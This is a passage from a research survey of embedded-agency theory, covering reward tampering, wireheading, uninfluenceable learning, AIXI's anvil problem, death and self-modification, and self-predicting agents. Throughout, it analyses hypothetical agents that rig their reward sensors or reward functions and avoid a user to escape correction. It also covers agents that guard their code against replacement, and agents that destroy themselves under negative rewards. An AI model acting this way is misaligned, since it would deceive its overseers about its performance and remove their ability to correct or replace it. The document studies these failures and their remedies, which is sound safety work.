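The second way is to use evidence from a world in which the agent didn't interfere. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a goal that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. If the agent has to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. If it has to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it has to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned it on, it can still write a message, but that message isn't evidence about its goal.

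Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent starts next to some money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one step away and its mother two, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the goal named by the first parent it reaches, and remains evenly split between the two goals if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to its mother, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as the correct one.

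| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
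| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks its father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to its mother to get an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its goal. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", and it takes the money before either can answer. The third case is unriggable, but the learner still asks the nearer parent, who is wrong half the time.

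This remedy tolerates tampering with the real channel, but the agent must predict what would have come through an undisturbed one. Everitt and colleagues point out that people's feedback must arise in the same way in the real and imagined worlds, so that the agent can learn about one from the other. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in the imagined world. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback: a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designer must therefore work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

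*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a simpler version, in which the agent predicts changes to its goal using a model that leaves out the agent's own influence on those changes. The post notes that this model doesn't have to be accurate. An inaccurate model can still remove the agent's incentive to steer those changes, but it could teach the agent the wrong goal.

### Checking the reward against the agent's beliefs

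*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy that uses an ordinary reward signal. A person or program with the true utility function sees the state of the world and sends the agent that state's utility as a reward. The agent treats this reward as evidence about the utility function, but it may be able to alter its sensor so that it receives a different number.

Treating rewards as evidence isn't enough to stop an agent from rigging its sensor. Suppose a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so the agent becomes certain that losing was right and scores 1. In general, every utility function that fits the evidence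 gives the state the utility that the sensor reported, so the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

The remedy uses two predictions about each state $s$. The first, $B(r \mid s)$, is the probability that the sensor will report reward $r$. The second, $C(r \mid s)$, is the probability that $s$ deserves reward $r$, given the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if these predictions agree in every state that might result.

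With the rigged sensor, the agent is certain that it will see a reward of 1 after losing. Its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids this plan. The rule still allows losing with an unrigged sensor, but that has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The rule works because it enforces the condition on expected belief. By Bayes' theorem, a reward $r$ multiplies the agent's belief in a utility function $U$ by the probability of $r$ under $U$ and divides it by $C(r \mid s)$. To find the expected future belief, we weight each result by $B(r \mid s)$ and add them up. If $B$ and $C$ agree, the weight cancels the division. What remains is

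$$C(U) \sum_r C(r \mid s, U) = C(U)$$

because the probabilities of the rewards under $U$ add up to 1.

The agent therefore uses its current beliefs about the goal to value each state, and gains nothing by changing the evidence. The designer doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks, or a way to tell from the agent's world model whether the sensor is accurate.

The designer does need the sensor to be accurate whenever the agent leaves it alone, and the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To set up the second prediction, she also needs a few states in which she is sure the sensor is accurate. In a toy experiment with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck on the highest reward, while under most settings the rule allowed only states with accurate sensors.

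The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. Longer interactions may be harder because the rule can miss some tampering. If the two utility functions in the chess example were equally probable, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, since each reward would still have probability 1/2. The agent would gain nothing from the swap in one step, but it would learn the opposite of the truth. If it could later act on what it had learned, it might have a reason to make the swap, as the agent with the switch did.

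### Tampering with the reward function or its input

Many systems compute rewards with a program that people can correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer that stores a general-purpose AI agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with such a system. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the reward program or interferes with the feedback that people use to train and correct it, as when a cleaning robot edits the program to return the maximum every time. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information about the world, as when the robot tapes a photograph over its lens.

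They illustrate the first with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$\theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The user wants only diamonds, but the program starts with the wrong settings, $\theta_d = -1$ and $\theta_r = 1$. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change each setting itself by stepping on a certain tile. An agent that maximises its total reward sets both to 1 and collects everything.

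#### Scoring the future with the present function

A common remedy is for the agent to score every possible future with its current reward function. Suppose a plan would put three rocks and one diamond in the area. If the agent first set both parameters to 1, the new function would score this result 4. The current function scores it $3 - 1 = 2$ whether or not the agent changes the parameters, so changing them no longer raises the plan's score.

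However, the agent may still care about its future reward function because that function affects what it will do later. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that takes this into account will try to preserve its present function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always act on its present function has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, so it lets the user correct the settings and then collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

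Armstrong's 2015 paper reaches a similar result by compensating the agent for changes to its goal. When the agent switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new utility is

$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}]$$

If the agent expected 10 from keeping $u$ and expects 3 from pursuing $v$, the formula adds 7, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore has no reason to cause or prevent the switch, or to care which new goal it gets. To define "no switch", Armstrong has the signal pass through a random process with a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. The agent has no incentive to corrupt this channel, but might dismantle it for raw materials. The agent would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

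Scoring the future with the present reward function also requires assumptions about the channel. Everitt and colleagues assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own future settings. If the agent plans around changes to its function, those changes must also reveal nothing else about the world. Otherwise, the agent might change the settings just to learn from the user's reaction.

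The remedy also makes it harder for the agent to plan for what it will learn. A drone that scored every future with its present mixture of goals would see no benefit in finding out where the customer was. With uninfluenceable learning, the agent can prepare for several goals it might turn out to have, which Everitt and colleagues consider an advantage. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns its goal through an uninfluenceable process but doesn't resist if people change that process.

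*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tries to apply this remedy in practice to reinforcement learning algorithms that estimate the value of actions, including in settings where the agent doesn't tamper directly with its reward or sensors.

#### Protecting the input

The present reward function does not protect against a false input such as the photograph over the lens. If the robot and the reward program share a camera, the robot has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs the images to navigate. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the reward program has its own camera.

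Their main remedy is Hibbard's idea of scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes. For this to work, the observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress on its task. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of a world model might represent 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would interpret the later version's numbers as 90% confidence that the room is dirty. The agent therefore has to score its plans with both its current world model and its current reward function.

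#### Looking only one step ahead

Another way to limit tampering is to restrict how far ahead the agent plans. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer who considers the action's likely long-term effects. Using the same kind of causal analysis as Everitt and colleagues, *MONA* shows that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, so it has no reason to set up a trick for later reward. But the agent can still affect the channel that carries the overseer's approval, and it has an incentive to make her think its present action will turn out well.

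## Death and self-modification

A robot that can reach the computer that stores its rewards can probably also reach the one that chooses its actions. It could crush that computer, or rewrite the goal stored there. The robot can weigh these events properly only if its world model can represent them, but a model with a Cartesian boundary places the choice of actions outside the modelled world.

### The anvil problem

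AIXI can't represent the destruction of the computer that chooses its actions. In a 2008 comment that Fox quotes in *Anvil Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that for this reason AIXI and a bounded version of it would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". They would treat dropping the anvil like any other untried experiment.

The usual reply is that AIXI can avoid its own destruction without understanding it, as long as it predicts that its inputs will stop or its outputs will lose their effect. Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is a clean floor and it has ten cycles left. In two candidate programs, the camera goes dark when the anvil lands. The arm still responds to commands in the first program but never moves again in the second. The robot still plans as if it will choose the best command in every later cycle of the second program, but those commands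 do nothing. Under that program, the robot would lose nine cycles of cleaning by dropping the anvil, which gives it enough reason not to drop it.

The robot could learn to favour the second program without being hit. If it has seen anvils crush other robots, a short program that treats all robots alike will predict that the robot's own arm would also stop working if an anvil hit it.

This reply resolves much of the problem, but the robot needs the evidence before it drops the anvil. Every learner faces this difficulty. In people, pain gives a warning before they do serious damage, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could give the robot a similar signal, such as a low reward whenever something knocks its casing, and it could learn to avoid knocks long before it understood why they mattered.

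Even a correct prediction of the crash may not help if the goal is about observations. AIXI adds up the rewards that a program outputs, even if no machine will be left to receive them. If a program predicts that the falling anvil will short-circuit the reward wire so that it carries a 1 forever, AIXI counts all those rewards.

AIXI has more trouble representing improvements to itself than damage. It can model some damage as interference with its commands on their way to the arm. But it already assumes that it will make the best possible choices later, so it can't represent a faster processor that would let it choose better. *The Problem with AIXI* treats this lack of self-improvement as a sign of the agent's Cartesianism, along with its belief that it is immortal and its having preferences only about its own experience.

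*Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI could solve the problem in practice. If engineers briefly interfere with the robot's processor and make it turn left when it would have turned right, ordinary AIXI takes the left turn as a given and learns nothing about its processor. The modified version works out what it would have done and treats the difference as the environment's effect on its command. After enough harmless interference, it could learn that physical events in a certain box corrupt its actions, and infer that an anvil on the box would corrupt them permanently. It would still not believe that its choices came from the box. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter study a different change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions together with its observations.

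### When the observations stop

AIXI's beliefs already contain something that resembles its own death. They form a semimeasure, because some candidate programs stop returning observations, and the shortfall at the next step is called the semimeasure loss:

$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)$$

Suppose the robot is about to drive towards the stairs. It assigns 4/5 of its belief to programs that would then return some image, and 1/5 to programs that would run forever without returning anything, so the semimeasure loss is 1/5. Hutter couldn't leave out the programs that stop returning images, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

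In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the next observation never comes, the agent's policy has nothing to respond to and the interaction ends. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward values this ending exactly as it would value a state with a reward of 0 forever. Such an agent can therefore plan around its death without explicitly representing it.

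#### The sign of the rewards

A reward of 0 forever is the worst possible outcome if all other rewards are positive, and the best if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment and has non-negative rewards will never take an action certain to kill it, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever it can.

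Suppose the cleaning robot has ten cycles left and would earn 0.9 in each. Cleaning is worth 9 and an immediate fatal fall is worth 0, so it cleans. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, cleaning is worth −1. The fall is still worth 0, so the robot chooses to fall down the stairs.

In most reinforcement learning models, subtracting the same amount from every reward makes no difference, because every plan loses the same total. But here, a plan that ends early avoids the later subtractions. Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state to the model and lowering its reward along with the others.

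Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An AI system that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, so designers wouldn't have to specify a tripwire condition that a clever system might get around. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. Without a safe way to destroy itself, it might try to provoke people into destroying it, which could be worse than having an agent that wanted to survive.

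#### Why survivors feel safe

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to estimate its chance of death, and the estimate has a systematic bias. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses that predict the same observations while it is alive, but one includes a 10% risk of death each cycle and the other includes no risk. Each cycle the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 cycles the odds are $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%. The robot now puts the risk in the next cycle at about 1%, even if the true risk is still 10%.

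Only the robot's death could have been evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the robot can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death approaches zero along the history it experiences, even when its environment is risky.

The agent doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In one example, it can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets the evidence of safety that surviving a jump would provide, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. By contrast, a robot that has driven close to the stairs many times without falling will become less and less worried about them.

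### Scoring histories that end

When the goal is a sum of rewards, the obvious score for a history that ends early is the total so far. A general utility function has no such default. If the robot gets one point when its last hundred images all show a clean floor, the designer still has to decide what it gets when a history ends after forty images. Wyeth and Hutter point out in *Value Under Ignorance* that replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function forces the designer to make this choice, and that the designer must first decide what the semimeasure loss means.

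If the loss is a chance of death, the finite histories are real outcomes and need their own utilities. Wyeth and Hutter show that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The loss at a history is the probability that the interaction ends there, and the agent can maximise expected utility as usual.

However, they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with the chance of death. The anvil example shows why it might not. An accurate program might keep returning black images after the robot has been crushed, while a program that stops producing output may just be a bad program. They argue that the loss can just as naturally be interpreted as total ignorance, where the world goes on but some of the agent's hypotheses no longer predict what it will do.

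#### The worst case among many

On the ignorance reading, the agent's beliefs allow every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a way of averaging with probabilities that don't add up properly, gives the lowest expected utility under any of these distributions.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to a future with utility 1 and 0.3 to a future with utility 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the worst possible continuation has utility 0, the integral is

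$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.62$$

If no continuation could be worse than 0.4, the missing part would count for 0.4 instead of 0, and the result would be 0.70. An agent that uses this integral follows a max-min rule, which means it picks the policy whose worst case is best.

#### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the choice of interpretation matters. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1.

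An agent that always takes action 1 gets

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 1 = 1$$

If it always takes action 2, the reward at step $t$ arrives only if the interaction has survived $t$ chances of ending, which has probability $2^{-t}$. The standard value, which counts nothing after the end, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2\left(\frac14 + \frac1{16} + \cdots\right) = \frac23$$

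The agent therefore prefers action 1 if it treats the ending as death.

If the agent instead treats the ending as ignorance, it expects a reward of at least 1 per step after its predictions run out, even in the worst case, because the only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. On average, 1/3 of the total weight falls on steps before the end and 2/3 on later ones. The later steps therefore add at least $\tfrac23 \times 1$, raising the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to at least 4/3. This increase is enough to reverse the agent's choice, though Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than 2/3.

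| Interpretation | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the designer has added 0 to the list of possible rewards, although the environment never delivers it. The worst case after the predictions run out is then 0 forever, as in death, and the agent goes back to action 1. It seems odd for a reward that never occurs to determine whether an agent takes a 50% risk at every step.

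The ignorance reading removes the suicidal effect of negative rewards. If the designer subtracts the same amount from every possible reward, the rewards imagined after the predictions run out fall too, so every policy loses the same total and the agent's choice doesn't change. But if the interaction really ends, an agent following this reading may be reckless. In the perilous environment, it takes action 2 and gets only 2/3 on average.

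#### What Wyeth and Hutter can guarantee

On either reading, Wyeth and Hutter need their continuity condition to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. On the death reading, the condition also covers finite histories, so a history that ends very late must have nearly the same utility as the endless history it resembles.

The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. If the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach its values from below, then the best value any policy can achieve is also lower semicomputable. As the computation runs, it finds more programs that return another observation, which moves probability from the missing part to definite continuations. The agent had already assumed the worst about the missing part, so this can only raise its estimate. If the agent instead treats silence as death and its rewards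 can be negative, finding that it will live longer may lower the estimate, so lower semicomputability is no longer guaranteed.

This result makes AIXI's values easier to approximate, but it doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable approximations to AIXI that earlier work found using a weaker property. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance of what comes next doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to one, but no standard way of doing this seems to preserve lower semicomputability.

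Wyeth acknowledges in *AIXI with general utility functions* that none of this tells a designer how to write a utility function that is both safe and useful. Having to score endings makes that harder. Suppose the designer scores each history by the fraction of its images that show a clean floor. A history that ends after a single clean image then gets a perfect score, so a robot that has just mopped the floor has a reason to destroy itself before the floor gets dirty again.

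### Agents that others can rewrite

An agent's code can also change without the interaction ending. To study this, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a setting for its delusion box, and proposes a program to run next, but the environment determines which program runs.

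They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. This agent may stop exploring. If an action once made the environment delete its program for a step, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

Ring and Orseau then argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. In the case they analyse, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 while letting other information through. It then gets the maximum reward whenever its program is intact and none otherwise, so it has the same utility function as the survival agent. It no longer needs to do the task its designers gave it, but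 it still needs to watch for threats to its code.

The equivalence is strict only for the optimal agent that already knows its environment, and it depends on what the replacement program does. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being replaced, so it would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion holds for real reward-seekers "under reasonable circumstances". This is plausible if most interference with an agent would also cut off its fake rewards.

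Survival is harder for the other agents that use the box, because they replace their observations with fake ones and can't see danger coming. The prediction-seeker has to choose between predicting perfectly and learning enough about the world to stay alive. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, since it needs its intelligence to learn, but it isn't satisfied just by staying intact.

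### The Simpleton Gambit

Sometimes an agent may want to be replaced. In the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment from Orseau and Ring, someone offers an agent maximum utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that can only take one default action. The forum article *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would accept, but warns that an agent that accepted because it misunderstood the offer could do very badly, since it could no longer act. Even when the offer is genuine, whether a maximiser should accept depends on which utility function it uses to judge the result.

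Heinisch compares three agents whose goals may change over time. She imagines that each agent's current utility function appears on a screen, and that the agent knows which function the screen will show in each possible future.

| What the agent maximises | Its response to the gambit |
|---|---|
| Utility by the function on the screen now | Indifferent, unless that function mentions the change itself |
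| The sum of what the screen shows in each cycle | Accepts if the later gain is greater than the immediate loss |
| Utility by the function on the screen at the end | Always accepts |

Suppose there are ten cycles left, and accepting the gambit gives a utility of 0 in the first and 1 in each of the other nine. An agent that adds up what the screen shows expects 9 from accepting. It accepts if its present goal would give it 0.6 per cycle, because it then expects only 6 from refusing, but it refuses if its present goal would give it 0.95 per cycle, or 9.5 in total. Heinisch compares this to people, who sometimes choose bliss over the power to achieve their goals, especially when they don't expect to achieve much.

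She preferred this agent to the other two and invited readers to find its flaws. One commenter replied that the agent would wirehead whenever it could influence its future utility function, because it would steer towards functions that were easy to satisfy.

The agent that uses the present function has a different flaw. It plans as though it will always act on that function, even when it knows the function will change. This can go wrong, as in another example from the comments, where the agent chooses A or B twice and its utility function changes in between.

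| Choices | Utility by the first function | Utility by the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses A first, expecting to choose A again and get 10. But by the second choice it has the second function, so it chooses B, which gives −1 under the first function. It would have done better to start with B, because it would then have chosen B again under either function, for a utility of 1.

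The commenters proposed a fourth agent, which judges the future by its present utility function but correctly predicts that it will later act on a different one. It refuses the Simpleton Gambit because, as a simpleton, it would do nothing for its present goal.

### When an agent keeps its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses three similar agents. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't take into account that changing itself will change what it does later. A realistic agent, like the commenters' fourth agent, uses its present function and does take this into account.

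Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the command, and may then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility. The realistic agent doesn't use it, because a future version that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using the command and not using it, so it might ruin itself by accident. They note that agents built on the dualistic assumption that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant.

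Hibbard had already proved that, under three conditions, an agent never chooses to change its policy, and so never changes its utility function. A replacement policy could do better by the agent's present utility function only by making a better choice after some observation. The current policy already makes the best choice after every observation, so no replacement can do better.

One condition is that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so its present and future versions rank plans the same way. If it instead looked a fixed number of cycles ahead, its later versions would care about cycles it now ignores. It might rewrite itself to stop them from making sacrifices for those cycles.

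The environment must also be unable to read or change the agent's program. Suppose a landlord inspects the code of every cleaning robot and admits only those that value quiet. A robot that wanted clean rooms might then clean more rooms by changing its goal to include quiet.

Finally, the agent must change itself only if this is a strict improvement. Otherwise, it could switch to another equally good policy. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition for realistic agents. They show that even if such an agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it adopts will still act optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches, though it might act badly in situations that never arise.

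Their proof assumes that the agent knows how each modification would change its later behaviour. They describe learning this from experience as an important next step. Such learning would be particularly hard for AIXI, because its hypotheses describe only what lies beyond the interface. Hibbard also warns that his result guarantees nothing about a physical machine, which may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

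An agent that keeps its goal will keep it even if the goal is bad, as did the agent that avoided its user and went on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues add that if a realistic agent's utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration its designers built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

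## Models that redraw or remove the boundary

An agent could learn how a modification would change its behaviour if its world model included itself. The simplest way to give AIXI such a model is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. The agent still sends actions and receives observations, but it now expects the same rules to explain both.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI considers programs that take actions as input and return observations. Joint AIXI considers programs that output the whole history, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots$, with no input at all. If $\xi(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$, it predicts the next observation by

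$$P(o \mid h, a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,o)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

It then plans to maximize expected reward, as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, it changes its beliefs merely by considering an action, because some programs assign that action a higher probability than others do.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two equally weighted hypotheses. In one, the floor is muddy and the robot mops with probability 0.9. In the other, the floor is clean and the robot mops with probability 0.1. Mopping removes mud half the time, and the robot can't look before it acts. Ordinary AIXI puts the chance of mud at 1/2 whatever it does. It expects a clean floor with probability 0.75 if it mops and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it mops. Joint AIXI treats mopping as evidence of mud. It expects a clean floor with probability 0.55 if it mops and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it doesn't mop.

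This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action would cause. The causal answer looks better here, though the evidential one has advantages when an agent deals with copies of itself.

Joint AIXI also has trouble learning. Its own choices are uncomputable, so none of its programs generates the actual history of its actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about those choices, so they suppose that an adversary picks the actions and ask whether joint AIXI still learns to predict the observations.

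Joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that just copies each action back. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, since a short program that copies its input never makes a mistake. A joint program has to produce the actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of copies falls to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

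The failure depends on the semimeasure loss, the missing probability that some theorists interpret as the chance of death. Normalisation removes it by rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If joint AIXI gives the copy a probability of 0.6 and the other observation 0.01, with 0.39 missing, normalising raises the copy's probability to about 0.98. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with real randomness, but the question is open.

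The negative result is a worst case. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never pick the ones that would mislead it, so we don't know whether it would learn well in ordinary environments.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Joint AIXI has this problem because it is more powerful than anything in its set of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why trying to fix this by adding the agent's policy to its hypotheses leads to a loop when there are two agents. If the second agent adds the first agent's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so does its best policy. The first agent's hypotheses may not include this new policy, and adding it changes the first agent's best policy too, and so on. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that use it.

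Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built such a set in 2015 using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can use the oracle to check whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if that given program also uses the oracle.

The oracle answers at random when the probability is exactly $p$, which prevents a paradox. Without this randomness, a program could create a contradiction by querying the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

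Reflective AIXI considers every program that can consult the oracle, and is itself such a program. The true world can therefore be one of its hypotheses, even if that world contains other reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They point out that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a randomised procedure can approximate the agent more closely the longer it runs. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would think about improving itself.

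Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI assumes it will make the best choice in every later cycle, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and chooses the best current action given that prediction.

For example, suppose a robot can either sweep now for a reward of 0.5 or fetch a mop, which earns a reward of 1 in the next cycle if the robot then uses it. AIXI fetches the mop. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to using the mop, its expected reward from fetching it is 0.4, so it sweeps. People reason the same way when they decide against a gym membership because they know they won't go.

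Self-AIXI starts out assuming that its policy and its environment are independent, so it wouldn't treat its own mopping as evidence of mud. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse code. A prior that favours short programs therefore makes an agent's own choices evidence about what similar agents will do.

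This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other copy does, defecting earns more, so an agent that treats the other copy's choice as independent defects. If an agent instead gives probability $p$ to the other copy choosing as it does, it expects $0.6p$ from cooperating and

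$$0.2p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.8p$$

from defecting. It cooperates when $p$ is greater than $1/1.4$, or about 71%.

If each agent gives some weight to the universe it is really in (the grain-of-truth condition), such agents approach a situation where each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely it resembles the others. The paper introduces an alternative to the reflective oracle that satisfies this condition.

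None of this changes what the agent's goal is about. Joint AIXI's reward is still part of its observation, and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still maximise a discounted sum of such rewards. A robot with a perfect model of itself could predict how its arm would tape a photograph of a clean room over its lens, and it would tape the photograph there if the images determined its reward. The designer could replace the rewards with a utility function over programs, as Mennen did for AIXI, but she could do that whether or not the programs describe the agent.

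### An agent made of the environment's bits

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the interface in two steps. They first extend their model of the survival agent so that the environment can rewrite the agent's memory as well as its code, though an outside computer still runs the code. The agent can then predict changes to itself, such as its owners installing new sensors.

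An agent in this position can't be as good as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks which code is running and always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to any other.

In the second step, the environment also runs the agent. We can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

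Let $s_1$ be the agent's initial program, and let $s_2, s_3, \ldots$ be the later states of whatever part of the world the goal refers to. The value of a sequence of states is

$$V(s_1 \ldots s_{t-1}) = \sum_{s_t} \rho(s_t \mid s_1 \ldots s_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(s_1 \ldots s_t) + V(s_1 \ldots s_t)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of the next state, $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, which takes a maximum wherever the agent acts, this one has no maxima, because the laws of the environment determine what the agent does. Maximization happens only beforehand, when somebody picks the program $s_1$ with the highest value from all programs up to a certain length.

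The utility function therefore takes states of the world as input, and Orseau and Ring let those states cover the entire environment. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells. Its utility might be 1 at each step until something destroys a certain pattern, its "heart", and 0 after that. The best initial square may then have to detect and avoid gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The goal could instead be to maximise the number of cells that are on anywhere in the grid.

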